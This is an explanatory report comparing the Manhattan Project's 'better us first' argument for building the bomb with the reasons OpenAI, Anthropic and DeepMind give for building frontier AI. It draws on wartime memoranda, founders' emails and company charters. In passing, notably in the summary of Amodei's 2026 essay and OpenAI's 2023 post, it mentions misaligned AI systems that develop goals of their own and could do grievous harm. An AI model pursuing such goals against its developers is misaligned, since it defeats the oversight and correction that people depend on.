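# "Better us first": the Manhattan Project's argument for building the bomb and its use by frontier AI companies

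## The wartime argument for building the atomic bomb first

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British help, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Several of the physicists who pressed for it dreaded the weapon, but nuclear fission had been discovered in a Berlin laboratory and they thought Germany might build a bomb first. This report uses "better us first" for the general form of their argument, that a careful actor should build a dangerous technology because a worse actor would otherwise build it first.

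OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind now make similar arguments for building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they themselves call dangerous. Each is a frontier AI company, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Their arguments are mostly about AGI (artificial general intelligence), which here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary and the differences often matter. Much of the danger they describe concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

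Governments have taken up the comparison too. In 2026 War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and security policy, collected examples. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the current race "Manhattan Project 2". Such comparisons focus on the project's scale and urgency. To judge an AI company's reasons for building, one needs to look at the period before the project existed, when a handful of people argued about whether to start.

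### Fission, chain reactions and critical mass

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles of the atomic nucleus, and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled from the Nazis to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. Frisch called the process fission.

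A nucleus that splits also throws out neutrons, usually about two. Each of these can split another nucleus, which throws out more neutrons, and the process can continue as a chain reaction. If each fission causes more than one further fission on average, the reaction grows with every generation. A chain reaction can run a power station if it is controlled, but it can explode if it isn't.

A lump of uranium explodes if it is above a certain size, called the critical mass. Fission produces neutrons throughout the lump, but neutrons escape through the surface. A smaller lump has more surface for its volume, and below the critical mass it loses neutrons faster than it makes them. A bomb can therefore consist of two pieces, each too small to explode, and a device that drives them together.

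A large obstacle to building the bomb was obtaining enough uranium-235. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's history of the programme (Gosling, 2010), more than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive reaction. Uranium-235, the promising isotope, makes up about 0.7 per cent. Isotopes are forms of one element that behave alike chemically and differ slightly in weight, so no chemical process can separate the two. Separating them in quantity meant building factories, which is why the bomb needed the backing of a state.

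The basic physics all spread beyond Berlin. Meitner and Frisch published in February 1939, and by March teams in Paris and New York had each measured enough spare neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to America, campaigned to keep such results secret, but talk of secrecy ended when the Paris team published.

### From a letter to a weapon

Most of the earlier dates below come from AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, a chronology that the American Institute of Physics maintains.

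| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Berlin |
| 2 August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter of warning to President Roosevelt |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
| 11 October 1939 | Roosevelt receives the letter and soon sets up a Uranium Committee |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls send the British government their memorandum on a "super-bomb" |
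| July 1941 | The British MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is practicable |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt approves research on a bomb, but not production |
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; the United States enters the war |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves the full programme |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
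| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

Szilard drafted the letter and Einstein signed it, because a president would read a letter from Einstein. Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005) reproduces the text, which is more modest than its reputation. Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction seemed almost certain in the near future, and that bombs were conceivable but "much less certain". A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, he wrote, but it might well be too heavy for an aeroplane. He asked for someone to keep the government and the physicists in touch, for attention to the supply of uranium ore, and for help in finding money, partly from private donors, but he did not ask Roosevelt to build a bomb.

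Einstein's letter to Roosevelt ended with its evidence about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments on uranium. These facts suggested that Germany was interested in uranium, but they did not show that anyone there was trying to make a weapon, and Einstein did not claim that they did.

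Roosevelt's new committee granted only $6,000 for experiments, though Szilard had estimated that the graphite alone would cost $33,000. The money arrived early the next year. Gosling traces even this first approval to Roosevelt's belief that the country could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such a bomb. So the fear of a worse rival getting the bomb was there from the start, when hardly anyone could say whether the weapon was possible.

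### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Otto Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham in England by 1940, changed that. He and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, asked what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, a question that earlier discussions had skipped. They gave their answer in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), which has a technical part and a strategic part. The strategic part is probably the clearest early statement of why a decent government might want an atomic bomb.

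The technical part covers the speed of the chain reaction and the amount of uranium it needs. With slowed-down neutrons, each generation takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. In about that time the heated uranium expands, so neutrons escape and the reaction stops, and the result is little better than ordinary explosive. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would sustain the reaction. They travel at about 10⁹ centimetres per second and, on Frisch and Peierls's figures, go 2.6 centimetres before they hit a nucleus, so a generation lasts 2.6 billionths of a second. A considerable part of the energy is therefore released before the metal has time to fly apart. Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, which gives a sphere of uranium the size of a golf ball, weighing about 600 grams.

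Frisch and Peierls's golf-ball estimate of the critical size was too small. According to a note added to the memorandum in 1994, a uranium-235 nucleus is a target only about a third as large as they had assumed. Neutrons therefore travel three times as far, and the critical radius is three times as long. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the critical mass is nearly thirty times as large. Frisch and Peierls did warn that the critical size was the one uncertain figure and that a larger one would make a bomb harder to build. But their error made the bomb look easier to build for Germany as well as for Britain, which made the German threat look closer.

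They then said they did not feel competent to discuss strategy, but the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that they went on to discuss it.

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum argued that the bomb would be practically irresistible as a weapon because no material or structure could withstand the explosion. It also warned that the wind would spread radioactive material for miles and that Britain could probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

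Germany might have fewer scruples about using the bomb. Frisch and Peierls said they had no information that anyone there had thought of the idea. But all the theoretical data were in print, and a separation plant might be too small to attract attention, so the lack of reports proved little. They suggested looking into activity at the Czech uranium mines, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius. Clusius, a Munich chemist, had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes.

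If Germany had the bomb or was going to get it, no shelter would protect people on a large scale. A country that can neither stop a weapon nor hide from it can do little except make its owner afraid to use it, so the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb. Separating enough uranium would take several months even if everything went well, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. Britain should therefore start at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb.

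This is an argument for deterrence. It gives Britain a reason to own a bomb so that nobody drops one on Britain, but its point about civilians is also a reason for Britain not to drop one itself. The argument depends on whether Germany has a bomb too. If Germany alone had one, Britain would be helpless. If both had one, each could threaten the other, and Frisch and Peierls hoped that this would be enough. In the end only the Allies had the bomb, so there was nothing to deter, and Frisch and Peierls had left open what the owner should do with it in that case.

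The men in charge by 1945 did not hold the deterrence argument. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, recalled in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that he never heard the President or any other responsible member of the government suggest that atomic energy should not be used in the war. The US Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* also records no responsible official questioning its use. The debate over using the bomb came late. The finished weapon served a different purpose from the one people had joined the work for, and no one had to refute the original purpose for that to happen.

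Frisch and Peierls's advice also contained a conflict between secrecy and speed. They thought it quite possible that no German had yet seen the connection between separating uranium and a bomb, and they pleaded for secrecy because a rumour might set a German scientist thinking. But they wanted production to begin as fast as possible, which would require committees, factories and many people who knew about the work. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, British discussion of the official report that grew out of their work probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the bomb. The attempt to get ahead of Germany may therefore have helped inform the Soviet Union.

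### How the case grew in London and Washington

That official report came from the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists whom the government had asked in spring 1940 to find out whether a bomb was feasible. They wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but by July 1941 they had changed their minds. The MAUD Committee (1941) described a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant costing roughly £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They recommended giving the work the highest priority.

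The committee noted in its report that its line of work would probably occur to "any capable physicist", Germans included. It also considered what would happen if the war ended before the bombs were ready, and concluded that the effort would not be wasted, short of complete disarmament, because no nation would want to be caught without so decisive a weapon. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a bomb in case Germany got one. The committee now had a reason to want one even if Germany was no longer a threat.

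The American version of the argument emphasized getting ahead and staying ahead, and said little about counter-threats. In May 1941, with the United States still at peace, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences under the physicist Arthur Compton reviewed the uranium research. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton argued that the country must not risk letting an enemy be first to put fission to military use. He thought the struggle might last a decade or more, and expected the first nation to control fission to gain an advantage that would grow as its applications multiplied. He was more cautious than the British about dates, since he did not expect bombs before 1945, and he allowed that six more months of work might show that a vigorous effort was no longer justified.

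Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime science office, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt authorized Bush to find out as fast as he could whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to go on to production without asking him again. In November, a further report from Compton's committee estimated the critical mass at 2 to 100 kilograms and the cost of separating the uranium at $50 to 100 million. Roosevelt replied on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten note that began "OK" and advised Bush to keep the papers in his own safe.

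*The Manhattan Project*, an online edition of Gosling's history, states that no single decision created the project and that earlier steps had made Roosevelt's approval of the full programme in December 1942 inevitable. Each step was sensible given the one before it, but nobody weighed the "better us first" argument once, at the start, with all the facts available.

### The six premises

The argument has six premises. The people who made it between 1939 and 1945 never listed them, but each can be found in what they wrote or did. We test each premise separately below, first against the wartime record and then against the record of the AI companies.

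1. It would be built anyway. If one builder holds back, another will go ahead, so holding back buys little safety. The MAUD Committee's "any capable physicist" is this premise in three words, and Frisch and Peierls had the same thought when they pointed out that the data were already in print.

2. A worse rival could be first. It takes more than a rival's existence to make this true. The rival has to be worse than the builder in some way that matters, and near enough to win. Stimson wrote that in 1941 and 1942 people believed the Germans to be ahead. What the Allies later learned was very different.

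3. A lead gives control. A lead is the time by which one builder is ahead of the next. Compton expected the first nation's advantage to grow. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, made a similar claim in Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*: if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer.

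4. The lead would be used to reduce danger. Being ahead is only time, and the builder has to spend it on something that makes the world safer. Two days after Groves's memorandum, in a paper for the new president, Harry Truman, Stimson (1945) held out the hope that if people could solve the problem of the weapon's proper use, they might bring the world into a pattern that would preserve peace. He wrote this less than four months before Hiroshima, and the solution was still an "if".

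5. Incentives would keep the builder careful. The builder must stay the sort of actor that deserved to be first, under whatever pressures building brings. Roosevelt's refusal to allow production without his further approval was a check of this kind. The pressure soon showed itself too. By the spring of 1942, on the Department of Energy's account, a programme that had had too little money and no deadlines had plenty of money and too little time.

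6. The builder would stop if the case for building failed. A reason that refers to a rival ought to lapse when the rival does. Compton's committee came closest to building this in: it proposed that a similar committee should reconsider the results after six months. That was a review of whether the physics worked, though, and not of whether Germany was really in the race. The MAUD Committee had already explained why work should continue after the war.

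Not every version of the argument needs all six premises. The deterrence version requires that a rival may get the weapon and that a counter-threat works. It doesn't require a lead, since a country that gets the weapon second can still deter its rival if it gets it in time. Compton's version requires a lead that lasts. If the argument is that building first will make the world safer, as Stimson hoped and AI companies usually promise, it depends heavily on the fourth and fifth premises. It helps to ask which version a speaker has in mind, because evidence that refutes one may not affect another.

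### What one precedent can show

The wartime case shows how the argument can fail, even when careful people make it. Intelligent, well-informed and mostly well-meaning people believed that they were in a race. Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to an atomic weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, yet Allied fears lasted until a 1944 mission dispelled them. The case also suggests checking what the evidence about the rival consists of, who decides on production, and whether anyone has set a date to revisit the question.

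The Manhattan Project alone can't establish how likely a "better us first" argument is to go wrong. Suppose an observer starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then learns of one case, which went wrong. The true rate then has a 95 per cent probability of lying between about 16 per cent and about 99 per cent. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the Manhattan Project as a randomly chosen technology race, when people remember it because of how it ended.

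It is also hard to say what the mistake was. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* records Einstein's later remark that he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail. But he could not have known that in August 1939, nor could Frisch and Peierls in March 1940. Although the fear of a German bomb proved mistaken, acting on it in 1940 seems defensible given the evidence then available and what a German monopoly would have meant. The argument is weaker for the later period, when the project had grown enormously but far less effort had gone into testing the belief that justified it.

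Finally, the wartime precedent applies only as far as the two cases are alike. The bomb was built by a government under an elected president, while the heads of AI companies, as War on the Rocks emphasises, have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. AI companies also make their money by spreading their models widely, whereas governments guard their nuclear weapons closely. The difference most relevant to Frisch and Peierls's argument is in the danger itself. Their counter-threat assumes that a weapon does what its owner wants and that its owner can be frightened. If the danger is an AI system that its own developers have failed to align, owning a second such system would deter nobody, and the case for building it has to rest on something other than deterrence.

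## The reasons OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have given

DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and each of the later two was partly a reaction to the one before. DeepMind's founders had no serious competitor. OpenAI's founders were afraid of DeepMind, which Google had bought by then. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought it was drifting from its mission. So OpenAI and Anthropic both started as the careful alternative to a company whose founders had also meant to be careful. The wartime argument was different in that Frisch and Peierls feared Germany because of its government, not because a well-intentioned project there had gone astray.

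The evidence for OpenAI's early reasons is mostly private email, which became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued the company. Anthropic gave its reasons in documents it wrote for the public and, in one case, for its own AI model. Private emails are usually a better guide to what people believed, though OpenAI's founders were also recruiting and negotiating when they wrote theirs.

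### DeepMind's case for a single careful effort

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London when few researchers considered AGI a respectable goal. They planned to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else, including problems in disease and physics. This reasoning doesn't depend on having a rival, because if AGI would do for medicine what they hoped, it would be worth building even if nobody else were trying.

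DeepMind's founders cited the danger of AI as a reason to take care. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that he thought AI was the greatest risk of the century. Hassabis has since called for an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory funded jointly by governments. In 2025 he proposed adding an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to watch for unsafe projects, and a political body to decide how people should use the systems.

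A CERN for AGI would look more like the Manhattan Project than any company does, since it would gather the best scientists into one state-backed programme. But "better us first" is a poor label for the idea, because the programme would aim to remove the race by having everyone work together, slowly, rather than to win it as the Manhattan Project did.

A single effort is also dangerous, because whoever runs it has no competitor to check them, and Musk saw this danger in DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote to his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the founders' correspondence, includes the message. Although it is good evidence of what Musk feared, he was competing with DeepMind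 for the same researchers and made the remark in an exchange about how much to pay them, so it is poor evidence of what DeepMind wanted.

DeepMind's founding argument also can't explain why the company builds as fast as it does today. Hassabis has said that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer if the choice had been his. Competition now seems to give the company a reason for speed that his original plan didn't need.

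### OpenAI's founding emails

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could get many of the top fifty or so people to join. He suggested that the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and that the people working on it would get start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

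This is the "better us first" argument in two sentences, and it's much thinner than the version of 1940. Frisch and Peierls had a calculation behind them, and they listed things to find out about Germany. Altman gave no reason for thinking AI unstoppable and didn't say what was wrong with Google. (One shouldn't make too much of what a short email leaves out.)

Musk's later emails fill part of the gap. In an April 2016 draft reply to a journalist, he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI because the wise course was to distribute AI's power widely, so that no one company or person controlled it. His stated objection was to anyone having sole control of the technology, whereas the Allied scientists had objected to Germany in particular. Musk's objection therefore applies equally to whoever develops AGI instead of Google.

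Altman's plan of June 2015 ran into this difficulty. He told Musk that the new laboratory should aim to build general AI before anyone else and then use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought a future in which power was widely spread would be the safest. But a foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

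OpenAI launched that December, and its founders publicly presented openness as their answer to concentrated power. Fortune (2026) found in the company's filings that its mission statement in 2016 and 2017 included the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In private, the founders had qualified that promise within a month of the launch. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the released emails, warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI had recruited from Google to lead its research, agreed that it could. He argued that if AI began to improve very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building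 AI, and Musk replied "Yup". In the same email, Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

Sutskever's reasoning seems sound, but it changes what OpenAI was offering. Many builders can check one another if everyone has the science, but if one organisation keeps the science and shares the benefits, everyone else has to trust it. Greg Brockman, another founder, was fairly candid about this when a fact-checker from Wired asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI gave away all its research. He said it did for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

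### Fears of China, Hassabis and Musk himself

China came up in the emails in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news story about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, in an email OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post defending itself against his lawsuit. His worry about theft fits oddly with "better us first", since a rival who steals the technology gets it sooner if the careful builder goes ahead. Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company that also made hardware from 2018, and at some point a government project, dated "when: ??". So at least one founder expected the work to end up under government control, roughly as the Manhattan Project had begun.

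By September the founders were negotiating over the for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be chief executive and have control at the start. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him on the 20th that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over.

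OpenAI chose which emails to publish and had an interest in how they made Musk look. But this one doesn't depend on OpenAI's word, because The Tech Emails Files, an index of court documents, lists it among the papers from the lawsuit.

Sutskever and Brockman's email may be the most careful passage in the founding correspondence, because they applied to OpenAI itself the suspicion that had justified it. They admitted that they had nearly missed the problem, because thinking about success had seemed "so hubristic" that they hadn't seriously considered the implications, and because the prospect of money in two or three years had made them less inclined to press the question of control. They believed that some other structure would avoid the danger, but they didn't work out who could be trusted with AGI.

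Brockman added a further limit in a January 2018 email about strategy. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to make clear that it wouldn't destroy the world in a close race. Who builds AGI first matters a great deal if the danger is misuse, but if the danger is that nobody can align it, "better us first" works only if the builder is more likely than its rivals to solve alignment. Brockman thought OpenAI was. He told Musk that it was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Five years later Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI staff, wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to reliably behave well.

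### From being first to being at the cutting edge

OpenAI made these private views public in its 2018 Charter. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI directly, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else to do so.

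OpenAI made four commitments. It would use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It would do the research needed to make AGI safe. It would also cooperate with other institutions, though it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. Its commitment to technical leadership included its reason for having to build AI itself. OpenAI said it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

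The Charter therefore sets a weaker requirement than Altman's email did. A company can be at the cutting edge without being first, and OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would therefore be enough for a project like OpenAI to be first. The Charter contains no argument for its central claim. Outsiders have sometimes shaped the rules for a technology they didn't make, and OpenAI gave no reason why AI would be different.

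OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It said that progress in safety and in capabilities often had to happen together, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to rise. It also argued for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, so that people and institutions could adjust to each one and would not have only one chance to get everything right. The Manhattan Project had no equivalent of this gradual release, since the public learned that the atomic bomb existed when the United States dropped one.

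The 2023 document also changed the argument about inevitability. OpenAI wrote that, because the upside of AGI is so great, it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Altman had already argued in his 2015 email that stopping was impossible, but the claim that it is undesirable is closer to DeepMind's original reasoning and makes the rival much less important. Frisch and Peierls wanted a bomb only because Germany might get one. OpenAI would apparently want AGI even if it had no competitors, so evidence that no competitor was close would not refute its case.

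"Forever" is a large qualification, however, because someone could accept everything in that sentence and still ask for a delay of ten or twenty years. To justify building now, OpenAI needs to show why waiting would be worse, either because people would miss the benefits in the meantime or because a rival wouldn't wait. It named such a rival in the same document. OpenAI wrote that a misaligned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work) could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could too. It nonetheless thought that slower progress would be easier to make safe and that AGI projects would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. It didn't say which danger to put first when speed reduces one and increases the other, and most of the later disagreement is about that choice.

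### OpenAI's principles in 2026

By 2026 the language of being first had almost disappeared. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that future power could either be held by a few companies with superintelligence or be spread among people generally. OpenAI's goal was to put general AI in as many hands as possible. "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," he wrote, and he expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. A policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June repeated the five principles from *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

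"Better us first" fits this statement badly. Altman describes a world in which no single builder should matter very much, and he argues for OpenAI on the grounds that it makes AI widely available. He repeats the fear of concentrated power found in the emails of 2015 to 2017, but the danger is now "a small handful of companies" rather than Google and Hassabis. OpenAI is plainly one of those companies, and Altman came close to acknowledging this when he wrote that it was a much larger force in the world than it had been a few years earlier and deserved an enormous amount of scrutiny.

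The title of The Decoder's article, *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions*, suggests a less charitable reading. Altman presents the company's huge purchases of computing power, and its data centres around the world, as results of its belief in universal prosperity. That principle and OpenAI's commercial interest favour the same conduct, so the text can't show which one motivates it. A case where they conflict would be a better test. OpenAI has also kept using the argument about national rivals. In its 2024 post about Musk, it said it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI.

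### Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is safety-focused in the sense that it gives reducing the dangers of AI as a reason for its existence, though this stated aim doesn't establish how it acts. Anthropic has given at least four reasons for building frontier AI, which are often treated as one argument but need different evidence.

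The oldest reason is the need to do safety research on frontier systems, which *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives as a major reason for Anthropic's existence. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers have to see how their methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic added that renting access to someone else's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers need the model itself to study its internal workings or change its training.

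This argument would hold even if Anthropic were the only AI company. It requires Anthropic to be close enough to the front for its research to be relevant, but not to lead. One could undermine it by showing that smaller models are good enough for the research, or by finding a way to give independent researchers deep access to other companies' models, perhaps by law. Anthropic would presumably reply to the second suggestion that research isn't enough, since it wrote that an organisation also needs the practical knowledge to build new safety methods into real systems quickly.

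Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the arrival of the dangerous technology, and called the choice between that risk and falling too far behind a "balancing act". It trained the first version of Claude, its AI model, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research at first, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also generally didn't publish research that would make models more capable.

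Critics think Anthropic abandoned this restraint. A post about Anthropic's ethics on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF...*, claims that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems, which it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Outsiders can't easily check what people understood from private conversations, and few actions would clearly break a promise to balance two risks. But the criticism does identify a gap in the research argument, which justifies keeping up with the frontier but not advancing it.

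*Core views* also contains a plan in case building advanced AI proves to be a mistake. Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing safety methods are already mostly sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic's role in that case would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic thought companies should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until they had good evidence against it.

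Finding out whether anyone should build something is an unusual reason for building it. A practical difficulty, as Anthropic recognised, is that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. The builder might therefore get the decisive evidence only when it was most dangerous to have built them.

### The "calculated bet", norms and policy

Among Anthropic's official documents, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the text the company uses to train Claude's values, contains the passage closest to the wartime argument. It concedes that Anthropic is in a peculiar position, since the company believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and builds it anyway. *Claude's Constitution* calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused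 developers at the frontier than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety.

The passage contains the claim that someone worse could build AI and, only as an "if", the claim that AI would be built anyway. It doesn't contain the claim that Anthropic must win, which an outside summary can easily add. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), for example, describes Anthropic as betting that careful companies should "lead" rather than withdraw, since nobody may be able to prevent powerful AI. Leading is more than being at the frontier, since a company in third place can also be at the frontier.

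Amodei had put the same idea to Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, in 2023, as a thought experiment. If everyone of good conscience refused to build AI systems, he said, the only people building them would be those who ignored the refusal, and that wouldn't be good. This is hard to dispute as a point about who would be left, but the argument also depends on the refusal not slowing the work. In his 2015 email, Altman had treated about fifty researchers as the ones worth having. If talent was that scarce, a large refusal would have slowed the work as well as changed who did it. Roose was unpersuaded for a different reason. He thought the argument depended on Anthropic's motives staying pure as the race intensifies.

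Askell and colleagues argue that Claude's commercial success pays for research on frontier models and also gives Anthropic more influence on "policy issues and industry norms". Both effects depend on how other people respond.

The claim about norms is that competitors will copy good practice. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, told Roose that he hoped for a "safety race", in which companies would compete to have the safest model. For that to work, competitors have to notice what Anthropic does, and customers or regulators have to reward it. A company might set such an example from second or third place, but not from far behind the leaders. Amodei made the related point that if a careful company never released a product, it might solve the safety problems while the public went on using other companies' unsafe models.

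The claim about policy is that governments listen to companies with the best models. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Anthropic helped pass laws in California and New York that require AI developers to disclose their safety practices, and supported another in Illinois. He adds that policymakers were hard to persuade before the dangers were visible, and that other companies have since come round to positions Anthropic had held for years. The laws show that Anthropic used influence to reduce danger in at least some cases, but not that the influence came from being at the frontier or that the laws would have failed without Anthropic. Both would have to be true for the laws to count as benefits of building frontier models.

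### Amodei's case for leadership by democracies

Anthropic's fourth claim, which Amodei makes mostly in his own essays, is that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear advantage in powerful AI. He argued for this strategy, which he called the "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what the world might look like if powerful AI went well. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against a race to build AGI and wrote *The AGI Entente Delusion*, thinks the strategy is "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests. He has also complained that a whole camp within AI safety now reasons that superintelligence is inevitable, so it had better come from their own group.

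In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". According to an abstract in an independent online bibliography, the essay covers five large risks, including AI systems that develop goals of their own, small groups that use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and governments that use it to establish totalitarian rule. He wanted strict controls on exports of AI hardware to counter the last of these. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported at the time that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Quartz noted that Amodei calls the trillions of dollars at stake the "trap", and read the essay partly as an advertisement for Anthropic as the one company that voices its worries publicly.

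*Policy on the AI Exponential*, written a few months later, gives Amodei's most detailed version of the argument about countries. He expects AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps within a year or two if present trends continue. A state with 100 million such workers could assign ten million each to military strategy, weapons design and other tasks. He thinks a nation even three years behind might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The leading state would then have a decisive advantage, meaning it could overrule every rival. If AI can make repression permanent, an autocracy with that advantage might never lose it.

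Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and the machines for making them, and deny both to adversaries. The members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. They would make membership attractive enough to draw in other countries, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. The proposal is close to what Stimson hoped for in 1945, except that Amodei has written down some of the steps.

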